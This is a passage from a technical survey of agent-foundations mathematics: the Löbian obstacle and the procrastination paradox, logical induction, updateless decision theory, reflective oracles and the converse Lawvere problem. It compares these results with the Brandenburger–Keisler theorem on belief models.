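If we add the missing axioms so that T trusts itself, T becomes inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show that self-trust would be a problem even for agents that don't use formal proofs. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have good grounds for believing that a later version will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, and no one ever presses the button.

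This is the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it cannot trust its next version, so it presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and warn that removing the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

One proposed cure is an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. This would allow endless rewriting without any theory having to prove its own soundness. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the theories in such a sequence have only *nonstandard* models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, "the button is pressed at some time" can be true because someone presses it at a time that counting up from 0 never reaches.

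Fallenstein found in 2013 that an infinite sequence of sound theories is possible if each trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every time ℓ, ψ holds at ℓ", where a computer can check ψ for any given ℓ. For example, ψ could be "up to time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world". "The button is pressed eventually" does not have this form. Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that discount future rewards, because a claim about a discounted infinite total can be rewritten as a claim about all its finite parts. The restriction to such statements seems acceptable for many safety goals, and it lets an agent justify rewrites indefinitely, but each version must use a different theory from the one before.

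Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two further constructions, which a workshop report, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, assesses. In *Marcello's waterfall*, trust passes down an infinite line of successors, but the agent procrastinates. A modified version, the *consistency waterfall*, does not. In *model polymorphism*, an agent can trust an exact copy of itself, though only about some of its goals. The consistency waterfall and model polymorphism both solve the obstacle and the procrastination paradox, so the report looks for other tests that they fail:

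- **The notebook problem.** An agent proves φ, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once proved φ, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer φ.
- **The imitation problem.** An agent sees a copy of itself work through the same hard decision and take an action. It knows that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it cannot conclude that the action is safe and save itself the work.
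- **The AI suicide problem.** An agent with a strict safety rule wants to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe later. A waterfall agent escapes by rewriting itself every time it examines its code. Model polymorphism passes this test.

Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on □φ, □□φ and so on as if they were φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, because the observer cannot tell how many boxes the copy's proof involved. It also doesn't remove the original obstacle. One commenter doubted that an agent should be able to imitate its copy at all, since each copy could rely on another and none would do the checking. In reply, the report's author added a condition that some copy must have decided for itself. The exchange repeats the procrastination paradox with copies in place of later versions of the agent.

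### Trusting one's future probabilities

Löb's proof depends on the rules of provability, and probabilistic belief does not obey them all. If an agent counts as believing whatever it considers at least 90% likely, distribution fails, because the agent may give 90% each to P and to "if P then Q" while giving only 80% to Q.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) defines a *logical inductor*, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. Its probabilities on day n, written ℙₙ, behave like market prices, and no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. The paper shows that a logical inductor comes to trust its later self. Given that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely, it assigns φ a conditional probability of at least 95%,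 even if it now considers φ improbable.

Stated this simply, the result is false for some sentences. Let φ be "on the later day, my probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, and the reasoner can see this in advance. So it should not adopt its later self's probability of 0.5 for φ.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by blurring the condition. Let f(n) be the later day, and let w be a weight that is 0 when ℙ_f(n)(φ) is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. If 𝔼ₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n, and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, then for large n

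𝔼ₙ[φ × w] ≥ p × 𝔼ₙ[w], up to an error that shrinks to zero.

So the reasoner trusts later probabilities only to limited precision, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) puts it in a shorter account. Given that the paradoxical sentence's later probability is exactly 0.5, the reasoner assigns the sentence a very low probability, but given that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it assigns roughly 0.5.

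This is the kind of trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for provers, because the reasoner does not need to know φ already. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and it covers beliefs, not decisions. In the discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant says that procrastination occurs in two other probabilistic systems, reflective oracles and a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano, and that agents built to press the button lack the desired trust in their successors.

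### Work in 2025 and 2026

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, drop the requirement of proof and study agents that maximize expected utility. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times, so a design tiles if its earlier stages trust the later ones.

Ordinary decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But an agent that decides after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it would want to change itself into one that pays. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit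 to before it saw anything. Such an agent pays and has no reason to change itself here.

Demski and colleagues prove a tiling result for two versions of the theory. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a response to every possible observation in one calculation. If only an agent's outward behaviour affects its payoff, a policy that involves self-modification is worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

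The original version, UDT 1.0, decides separately after each observation. The proof of the most informative result compares an ordinary action with one that looks the same but also modifies the agent so that it must do b on a later occasion. The self-modifying action is worth as much as the ordinary one, given that the agent will later do b anyway, and this is at most the value of the best pair of actions for the two occasions. If the agent expects its later choice to be as good as the later action in that pair, it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

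Here the agent needs to know only how it will choose later, not what it will do. But the proof assumes that the agent already estimates the value of that choice at least as highly as it would if it knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption plays the role that "if it is provable, it is true" played for the earlier agents. Löb's theorem does not rule it out, but the proof does not explain how an agent could come to satisfy it.

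The result also covers only self-modifications that change a single later response. Demski and colleagues call their theorems mathematical sketches and hope to base better ones on logical induction. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is awkward for a theory in which the agent should act on its earliest point of view. Demski and colleagues conjecture that additional conditions on the agent's beliefs will make a tiling theorem possible.

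James Payor's lemma, which approaches trust through cooperation, states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Since x implies □x → x, necessitation and distribution give □x → □(□x → x). Combined with the hypothesis, this gives □x → x. Necessitation then gives □(□x → x), and x follows by the hypothesis. Unlike Löb's proof, this one needs neither internal necessitation nor a self-referential sentence.

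Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose that each member cooperates if and only if T proves □x → x. The lemma's hypothesis then holds, so everyone cooperates. The members prove that they can trust proofs of x, but they also prove x itself, as Löb's theorem requires. Everyone here knows in advance which action is in question, so the lemma does not let an agent trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee.

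Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues for a broader limit. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to self-modification and concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after its next change. In his view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

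The argument concerns a different task, so it does not strengthen the Löbian obstacle. An algorithm for Rice's problem must answer correctly for every program, but an agent that designs its own successor can choose one that is easy to prove safe and reject the rest. The Löbian obstacle is troublesome because it affects even this agent, whose successor may be almost identical to it.

### The comparison with Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem

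Fallenstein and Soares list Russell's paradox, the halting problem and the theorems of Gödel and Tarski as diagonal limits on what a formal system can express about itself. The Löbian obstacle and the Brandenburger–Keisler theorem share this link to Russell's paradox. The rest of the comparison below comes from the definitions of the two results.

| | Brandenburger–Keisler theorem | Löbian obstacle |
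|---|---|---|
| Basic notion | Which states see which | What a theory proves |
| Parties | Two players with beliefs about each other | An agent and a successor with the same theory |
| Diagonal construction | The set D | The sentence ψ |
| What is missing | A state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D, if the model has every other belief on the list | A proof of "if P is provable, then P", for each P that the theory does not prove |
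| Ways out | Restricted languages | Different theories, or trust that does not rest on proof |

The diagonal constructions in Löb's theorem and the Brandenburger–Keisler theorem both fit Lawvere's lemma, under which every operation has a fixed point if every function has a name. In arithmetic, every formula has a number that serves as its name, so the operation that turns a sentence S into "if S is provable, then P" has a fixed point, ψ. Because ψ exists, a consistent theory cannot prove that everything it proves is true. In a belief model, the names would be states of Ann, one for each definable set. The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem uses the lemma in the contrapositive. Negation has no fixed point, so these states cannot all exist.

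Although belief and provability look similar, they differ on consistency. A player in a belief model always considers at least one state possible, so no player ever believes a contradiction. Since this is true in all of Bob's states, Ann always believes that Bob is consistent. A consistent theory, by contrast, cannot prove its own consistency.

Players can even trust each other completely. In the four-state model from which the patching began, if Ann considers one of Bob's states possible, then Bob, in that state, considers Ann's actual state possible. So whatever he believes about her in that state is true. The same holds with the players exchanged.

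In this model, □p means "Ann believes that Bob believes p". Ann's two states, x₁ and x₂, reach each other and themselves, so □p is true at both if p is true at both, and false at both otherwise. Necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation all hold, and □p → p is true everywhere. If Löb's theorem applied, every statement about Ann would be true in both of her states, but "Ann is in x₁" is not. The proof fails because it needs a statement ψ that is true exactly where □ψ → P is, and no such ψ exists when P is "Ann is in x₁". If ψ were true at both states, □ψ would be too, so □ψ → P would be false at x₂. If ψ were false at either state, □ψ would be false at both, so □ψ → P would be true at both.

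The parties also differ, because a successor's proofs are mostly about the world and it need not think about its predecessor at all. The circularity that a diagonal argument needs comes from the shared theory. A version of the obstacle with two different theories is closer to Ann and Bob. Suppose theories A and B each trust the other's proofs. Then B proves that A is consistent. A can prove that B proves this, and since A trusts B, A proves its own consistency, so A is inconsistent. The same reasoning works for a longer circle of theories, just as Brandenburger and Keisler's does for more players. However, belief models allow mutual trust, as the four-state model shows. A contradiction arises only when the players must also be able to assume whatever they can describe.

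The two cases also differ when there is no circle. An infinite sequence of theories, each proving the next sound, has only nonstandard models, whereas Başkent's infinite queue of players has an ordinary belief model in which every statement on the list is true somewhere.

"Assumes" has no counterpart in the Löbian obstacle. For a theory, a strongest belief would be a single theorem from which all the others follow. Neither Peano arithmetic nor ZFC has one if it is consistent, because finitely many axioms are not enough for either. So an assumption that no state holds resembles a trust that no proof supports mostly in wording. Still, both results describe truths that are out of reach for a particular player or theory but not for all others. Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D, but a third player could, since D describes only what Ann and Bob see. Similarly, T cannot prove its own consistency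 if it is consistent, but a stronger theory can.

Attempts at repair also follow the same pattern. In the patched model, giving Ann the belief that Bob assumed D changed D itself. Similarly, adding "T is consistent" to T as an axiom creates a new theory that proves T is consistent, but the question is now whether the new theory is consistent, which it does not prove.

The two obstacles differ most in how they can be avoided. Brandenburger and Keisler obtain complete models by removing "not" from the language, which also removes "if … then". Löb's proof never uses "not". It does need "if … then", so removing that would block the proof, but an agent could then no longer say "if P is provable, then P". Limiting trust to simple statements, as Fallenstein did, does not help either if the successor is to keep the same theory. The sentence 0 = 1 is simple, and a theory that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable,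 then 0 = 1" proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent theory. Fallenstein therefore also had to change the theory at every step.

Logical induction is a closer parallel, because it and the topological belief model both make the paradox harmless by giving up exact boundaries. In the topological model, Bob cannot assume D but can assume D together with its limit points, and the state that causes the trouble lies on the boundary. A logical inductor cannot trust a sharp condition on its later probabilities but can trust a blurred one, and the problematic sentence has a later probability close to the threshold. The methods are similar, but the topological model limits what a player can assume, while logical induction limits how precisely a reasoner can refer to its later beliefs.

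We can't derive either theorem from the other simply by translating "believes" as "proves" or the reverse. Löb's theorem fails for belief in every belief model, because "no player believes a contradiction" holds at every state. Brandenburger and Keisler's proof relies on players' assumptions, which have no counterpart in theories like ZFC. The Knower paradox may connect the two theorems, because its sentence resembles ψ and Holliday and Pacuit derive it in the same way as the paradox of Ann and Bob. However, they derive only the verbal paradox, not the theorem about models.

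## Diagonal limits on agents that model themselves

The Löbian obstacle concerns what an agent can prove about a reasoner like itself. Agent foundations also studies what an agent can represent and predict about a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces this subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold in his mind in full detail, and because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that environment, and she has to predict her own decisions along with other facts about it.

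People often run together three claims about agents like Emmy:

- An agent smaller than its world cannot store a full copy of it.
- No program correctly predicts every program that can consult the prediction and do the opposite.
- No consistent and sufficiently strong theory defines truth for its own sentences.

The claims about prediction and truth rest on a diagonal argument like Brandenburger and Keisler's. The claim about storage does not.

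### Storing a copy of the world

Suppose the state of the world consists of 10 bits, and the agent's memory is 4 of them. The world has 1,024 possible states and the memory has 16, so on average each memory state must represent 64 states of the world. The agent cannot record every state exactly, no matter how it uses its memory.

This argument only counts states, and it has two gaps. An infinite world can contain a full copy of itself, just as we can pair every whole number with an even number. And a regular world may have a short description. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than the world could know the true physics and initial conditions but work out their consequences only roughly. Standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't describe such an agent, because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

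Even if none of the agent's hypotheses is right, Bayesian updating still guarantees fairly good predictions. If the agent initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/1,000, its total prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, will never exceed that hypothesis's error by more than log 1,000. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and that its estimates of averages or hidden causes may be badly wrong.

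An agent can, however, have a complete description of itself. A theorem of Stephen Kleene lets us write a program that has access to its own code, or two programs that have access to each other's. Difficulties begin when the agent reasons from that description, as Demski and Garrabrant show with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that knows its own code can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10.

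Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Both halves of P are then true, the second because the agent does not take the $10. So the agent's theory proves that P is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

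### Predicting a program that defies the prediction

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limit on prediction with a road under construction. Someone wants to draw an accurate map of its final route, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. The map is part of the world, so changing it changes the road.

For the general argument, suppose that a program called Predict takes the code of any program and always answers 0 or 1 as its prediction of that program's output. We write a program called Defy, which runs Predict on Defy's own code and outputs the opposite of Predict's answer, so Predict is wrong about Defy.

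No amount of extra memory would remove this limit on Predict. Anyone else can find out what Defy does by running it. Predict could do the same if it did not always have to answer, but Defy would then run Predict, which would run Defy again, and neither would ever finish.

Two deterministic programs that know each other's code cannot both predict the other's move correctly and play to win at Matching Pennies. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it also takes part in the game.

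A stronger predictor still faces this limit. In computer science, an *oracle* is a device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle that can determine which ordinary programs halt makes those programs predictable, but not the programs that use the oracle. Predicting these takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

### Defining truth

Let T be a theory that contains arithmetic, and write ⌜S⌝ for the number that Gödel's method gives to a sentence S. To define truth for its own sentences, T would need a formula True such that, for every sentence S, T proves

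True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S.

But Gödel's method also yields a sentence L, a formal version of the Liar, for which T proves

L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

If we take S to be L, the two lines together give L ↔ ¬L, so T is inconsistent. This is Tarski's theorem. A stronger theory can still define truth for the sentences of T, just as an outsider can predict Defy.

### Answering at random in borderline cases

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction about prediction by letting both the programs and the oracle make random choices. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½. The program then outputs 0 if the oracle returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". The table shows what happens for different probabilities of a "yes".

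| Probability that the oracle answers "yes" | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | borderline |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |

An oracle that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" is wrong. So is one that answers "yes" 30% of the time, because it should then always answer "yes". The oracle is consistent only if it answers "yes" half the time. The program's output probability then equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random.

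A *reflective oracle* treats all programs this way, including those that consult it. It takes a program M and a threshold p, and meets three conditions:

- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, it answers "yes";
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, it answers "no";
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer "yes" with any probability.

The oracle is still informative even though some of its answers are random. If we ask about the defiant program with a threshold of 0.49, the answer is always "yes", and with 0.51 it is always "no". Another program can therefore find the output probability to any precision by varying the threshold. If the defiant program instead asks about a threshold of 0.8, the oracle answers "yes" 20% of the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

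### Why a reflective oracle exists

Suppose the oracle answers "yes" to the defiant program's question with probability x. Let F(x) be the set of probabilities that the three conditions then allow. F(x) contains only 1 when x is below ½, only 0 when x is above ½, and every number from 0 to 1 when x is ½. The oracle is consistent if x belongs to F(x).

The graph of F runs along the top until x reaches ½, drops vertically to the bottom and continues there. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal, at height ½. If the oracle could not answer at random, the graph would have no vertical part and would not meet the diagonal.

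Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing in any number of dimensions. It requires that the points form a compact convex set, that each F(x) be convex and non-empty, and that the graph contain its limit points. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version to all programs at once. Each point lists, for every program, an output probability and the oracle's probability of a "yes" at every threshold.

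F checks the output probabilities one step of computation at a time. For example, suppose a program begins by consulting the oracle, which answers "yes" with probability q. The program's probability of outputting 1 must then be q times its probability of outputting 1 after a "yes", plus (1 − q) times its probability of doing so after a "no". A list that belongs to the set F assigns to it satisfies every such condition, so it describes a reflective oracle.

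The proof also covers programs that may run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.3 and "no" for thresholds above 0.7.

For finitely many questions, Fallenstein and colleagues can construct the oracle from a game. The game for the defiant program has three players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering "yes", and a copy player supplies an independent sample of the oracle's answer. An auxiliary player keeps the copy's probability equal to the main player's through a variant of Matching Pennies. If the main player chooses 1, its payoff is 1 when the copy chooses 0 and 0 otherwise. If it chooses 0, its payoff is always ½. In equilibrium, the main player chooses each option with probability ½.

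### Players who consult the same oracle

The construction also works in the other direction, since agents that consult a reflective oracle play equilibria. Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The probability that the program outputs 1 exceeds ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent takes action 1 if the oracle answers "yes" to the threshold ½, and action 0 otherwise. For example, if action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes action 0.

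In Matching Pennies, let a be the probability that Ann plays heads and b the probability that Bob does. Ann wins if the coins match, Bob wins if they differ, and a win is worth 1. The formula gives b for Ann and 1 − a for Bob, so Ann plays heads if Bob is more likely to play heads, and Bob plays heads if Ann is more likely to play tails. If Ann is more likely to play heads, then Bob plays tails, so Ann must play tails too, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out Ann being more likely to play tails, and only a = b = ½ is consistent. In general, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by choosing differently, exactly when the oracle meets its conditions for the players' questions.

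There can be several reflective oracles. Suppose Ann and Bob both win if their coins match. The formula then gives b for Ann and a for Bob, so each imitates the other. One oracle makes both play heads, another makes both play tails, and a third makes each play heads or tails with equal probability. If Ann consults the first and Bob the second, she expects him to play heads, but he plays tails.

The need for a shared oracle is a weak point in recent work on players who learn about each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players approach equilibrium in a repeated game if each gives positive probability to how the others actually play. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a set of strategies for which this works, even though each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the whole set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form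 (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs such a set from reflective oracles. Some of these oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it may never be clear when they have settled. According to the paper, this makes reflective oracles at least distantly plausible in the real world, but the assumption that all players use the same one is hard to justify.

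A grain of truth is a weaker requirement than completeness. In a belief model, Ann must see Bob's actual state, but she need not believe or assume anything in particular. A model in which every state sees every other would qualify. The grain of truth problem is difficult because players must also compute their best strategies.

Demski and Garrabrant credit reflective oracles with treating agents like any other part of the environment, but object that these agents have unlimited computing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that is accurate only about programs that finish quickly enough.

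### A probabilistic definition of truth

In 2013, Paul Christiano and co-authors found a related way around Tarski's theorem. They replace the formula True with a symbol ℙ for the probability of a sentence, and they allow sentences to contain ℙ. They require that if the probability of S lies strictly between a and b, the theory assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "ℙ(⌜G⌝) < ½". If the probability of G were below ½, the theory would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G. If it were above ½, the theory would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability of G is exactly ½. The theory assigns probability 1 to the statement that ℙ(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and does the same for any closer bounds around ½, yet it assigns probability ½ to the false statement that ℙ(⌜G⌝)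 is below ½. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that such probabilities exist. A logical inductor's trust in its later self must be blurred in a similar way.

### Garrabrant's question

A reflective oracle can describe every program that consults it. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant asked a similar question about continuous functions, which is whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. This is sometimes called the *converse Lawvere problem*.

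We can think of the points of X as agents. Each agent observes another and then cooperates with some probability, so its policy is a function from X to [0, 1]. Garrabrant's map would assign a policy to each agent so that every continuous policy is assigned to at least one agent.

Lawvere's lemma does not rule this out. It implies only that every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is true anyway. Even the function that takes each probability v to 1 − v has the fixed point ½.

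The question is also a version of completeness for a single player. In a belief model, one of Ann's states either reaches another or does not. If states could reach each other to any degree between 0 and 1, completeness would require, for each continuous function p, a state c that reaches every state x to degree p(x). Garrabrant is looking for the map that sends each c to its p.

Cantor space, from which Brandenburger and Keisler built their topologically complete model, does not work here, for two reasons. The first is that Cantor space is compact, and a continuous map takes a compact space onto a compact one. The belief model works because the compact subsets of Cantor space form a compact space. The space of continuous functions from Cantor space to [0, 1] is not compact, so no continuous map takes Cantor space onto it. To see that it is not compact, let fₙ be the function that gives the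 nth digit of a sequence. Any two of these functions differ by 1 at some sequence, so no subsequence of them converges.

The second reason would apply even without compactness. Let s be the map, and let d(x) = s(x)(x) be the probability that agent x cooperates with a copy of itself. Cantor space can be split into two separate pieces so that d is below ⅔ on the first and above ⅓ on the second. Let f be 1 on the first piece and 0 on the second. Then f is continuous, because the pieces do not touch, and differs from d everywhere. But f would have to be s(c) for some c, which would give f(c) = s(c)(c) = d(c). So X must be connected enough to prevent such jumps.

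### Where the question stands

No other compact space of the usual kind works either, nor does any manifold, such as a line, a surface or a higher-dimensional space, or any countable union of manifolds. In the preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) claims that no space at all works. McCallum assumes that such a map exists and passes to a small model of analysis. According to McCallum, some continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has no fixed point in that model, whereas Lawvere's constructive argument would supply one.

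This step fails for the interval. The model satisfies a set of axioms called RCA₀, which is enough to prove the intermediate value theorem. If f maps [0, 1] continuously to itself, f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it is 0 somewhere in the interval, and f has a fixed point in the model too. Such models contain functions without fixed points only in two or more dimensions, as in V. P. Orevkov's 1963 construction for the square.

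McCallum also proposes a variant with two topologies on one set, the strings of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. The set with the finer topology maps continuously onto the set of functions that are continuous for the coarser one. For Lawvere's argument to work, the diagonal function d must also be continuous for the coarser topology. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that this condition does not follow from the existence of the map, and does not reproduce McCallum's topological proofs. The condition cannot hold here, because the set with the coarser topology splits into separate pieces, as Cantor space does, so a function that jumps can again differ from d at every point. Garrabrant's original question therefore still appears to be open.

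The answer is yes if we replace "continuous" with "computable with a reflective oracle" and let X be the whole numbers. Number all the programs that may consult the oracle. A single program can take any i and n and output 1 with the same probability as program i does on input n. If program i might not halt on n, the oracle still assigns a definite probability to the output 1, which the single program simulates by bisection, querying the oracle at the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. So every function from whole numbers to [0, 1] that is computable with the oracle gives some program's probability of outputting 1 on each input. One such function maps n to the probability that program n outputs 0 on input n. The program i that computes this function must output 0 and 1 with equal probability on input i.

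This version also yields Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. But the derivation is circular, because the proof that the oracle exists uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's.

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) derives Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's lemma by changing the logic. It constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own intuitionistic logic, in which the whole numbers map onto the set of all functions from whole numbers to [0, 1], so the lemma gives the theorem directly.

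Their construction starts from a sequence discovered by Joseph Miller. The sequence already contains any number in [0, 1] that a program can compute from it, provided that the result does not depend on which approximations to the sequence's members the program receives. Cantor's method of finding a number outside the sequence does not meet this condition. At each step it picks a smaller interval that avoids the next member. When that member is near the middle, two choices are possible, and the approximations determine which one the program makes. The function that jumps to avoid d fails in the topos for a similar reason. Defining it requires choosing, for each number n, between "d(n) is below ⅔" and "d(n) is above ⅓", and where both are true the logic provides no general way to choose.

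### What takes the place of D

The limit on storage resembles Brandenburger and Keisler's preliminary counting argument, since both compare the number of possible representations with the number of things to represent. Their main theorem is more like the limits on prediction and truth.

| | Prediction | Truth | Brandenburger–Keisler theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the circularity | Programs have access to their own code | Sentences have numbers | Ann's states reach her own states by way of Bob |
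| Diagonal construction | The program Defy | The sentence L | The set D |
| What cannot exist | A program that always answers and is always right | A formula that defines truth | A state in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D |
| Way out | Random answers in borderline cases | Probabilities known only within bounds | A language without "not", or only compact sets |

The prediction limit concerns accuracy, since Predict can answer the question about Defy but gets it wrong. Ann's limit is stricter in one respect, because she cannot believe, even mistakenly, that Bob assumes D. It is looser in another, because her missing belief makes a model incomplete only if Bob can assume D, whereas Predict is wrong about Defy whatever else it can do.

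All three arguments use a reversal of two values, which has no fixed point. The reflective oracle adds values between 0 and 1, so that the reversal has a fixed point at ½. The topological belief model keeps the two values but excludes the reversal, because negation does not preserve compactness.

Each remedy suits its own problem. An analyst who builds a belief model chooses the players' language and can leave out "not". No one can restrict programs this way, because any program that receives an answer can do the opposite, so the oracle has to work even when programs negate its answers. Random answers do not help in a belief model as Brandenburger and Keisler define it, because a state there either sees another or does not, with no borderline cases to randomize.

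The two literatures drew these ideas more from shared sources than from each other. Fallenstein and colleagues discuss Matching Pennies and cite Binmore, but not Brandenburger and Keisler. The clearest link is Lawvere's lemma. Abramsky and Zvesper used it to analyse Ann and Bob, and McCallum's work on it responds to a problem that MIRI posed about decision theory for AI systems. Bauer and Hanson, whose paper is dated April 2026, cite no work from agent foundations, although their topos contains the kind of map that Garrabrant asked for.
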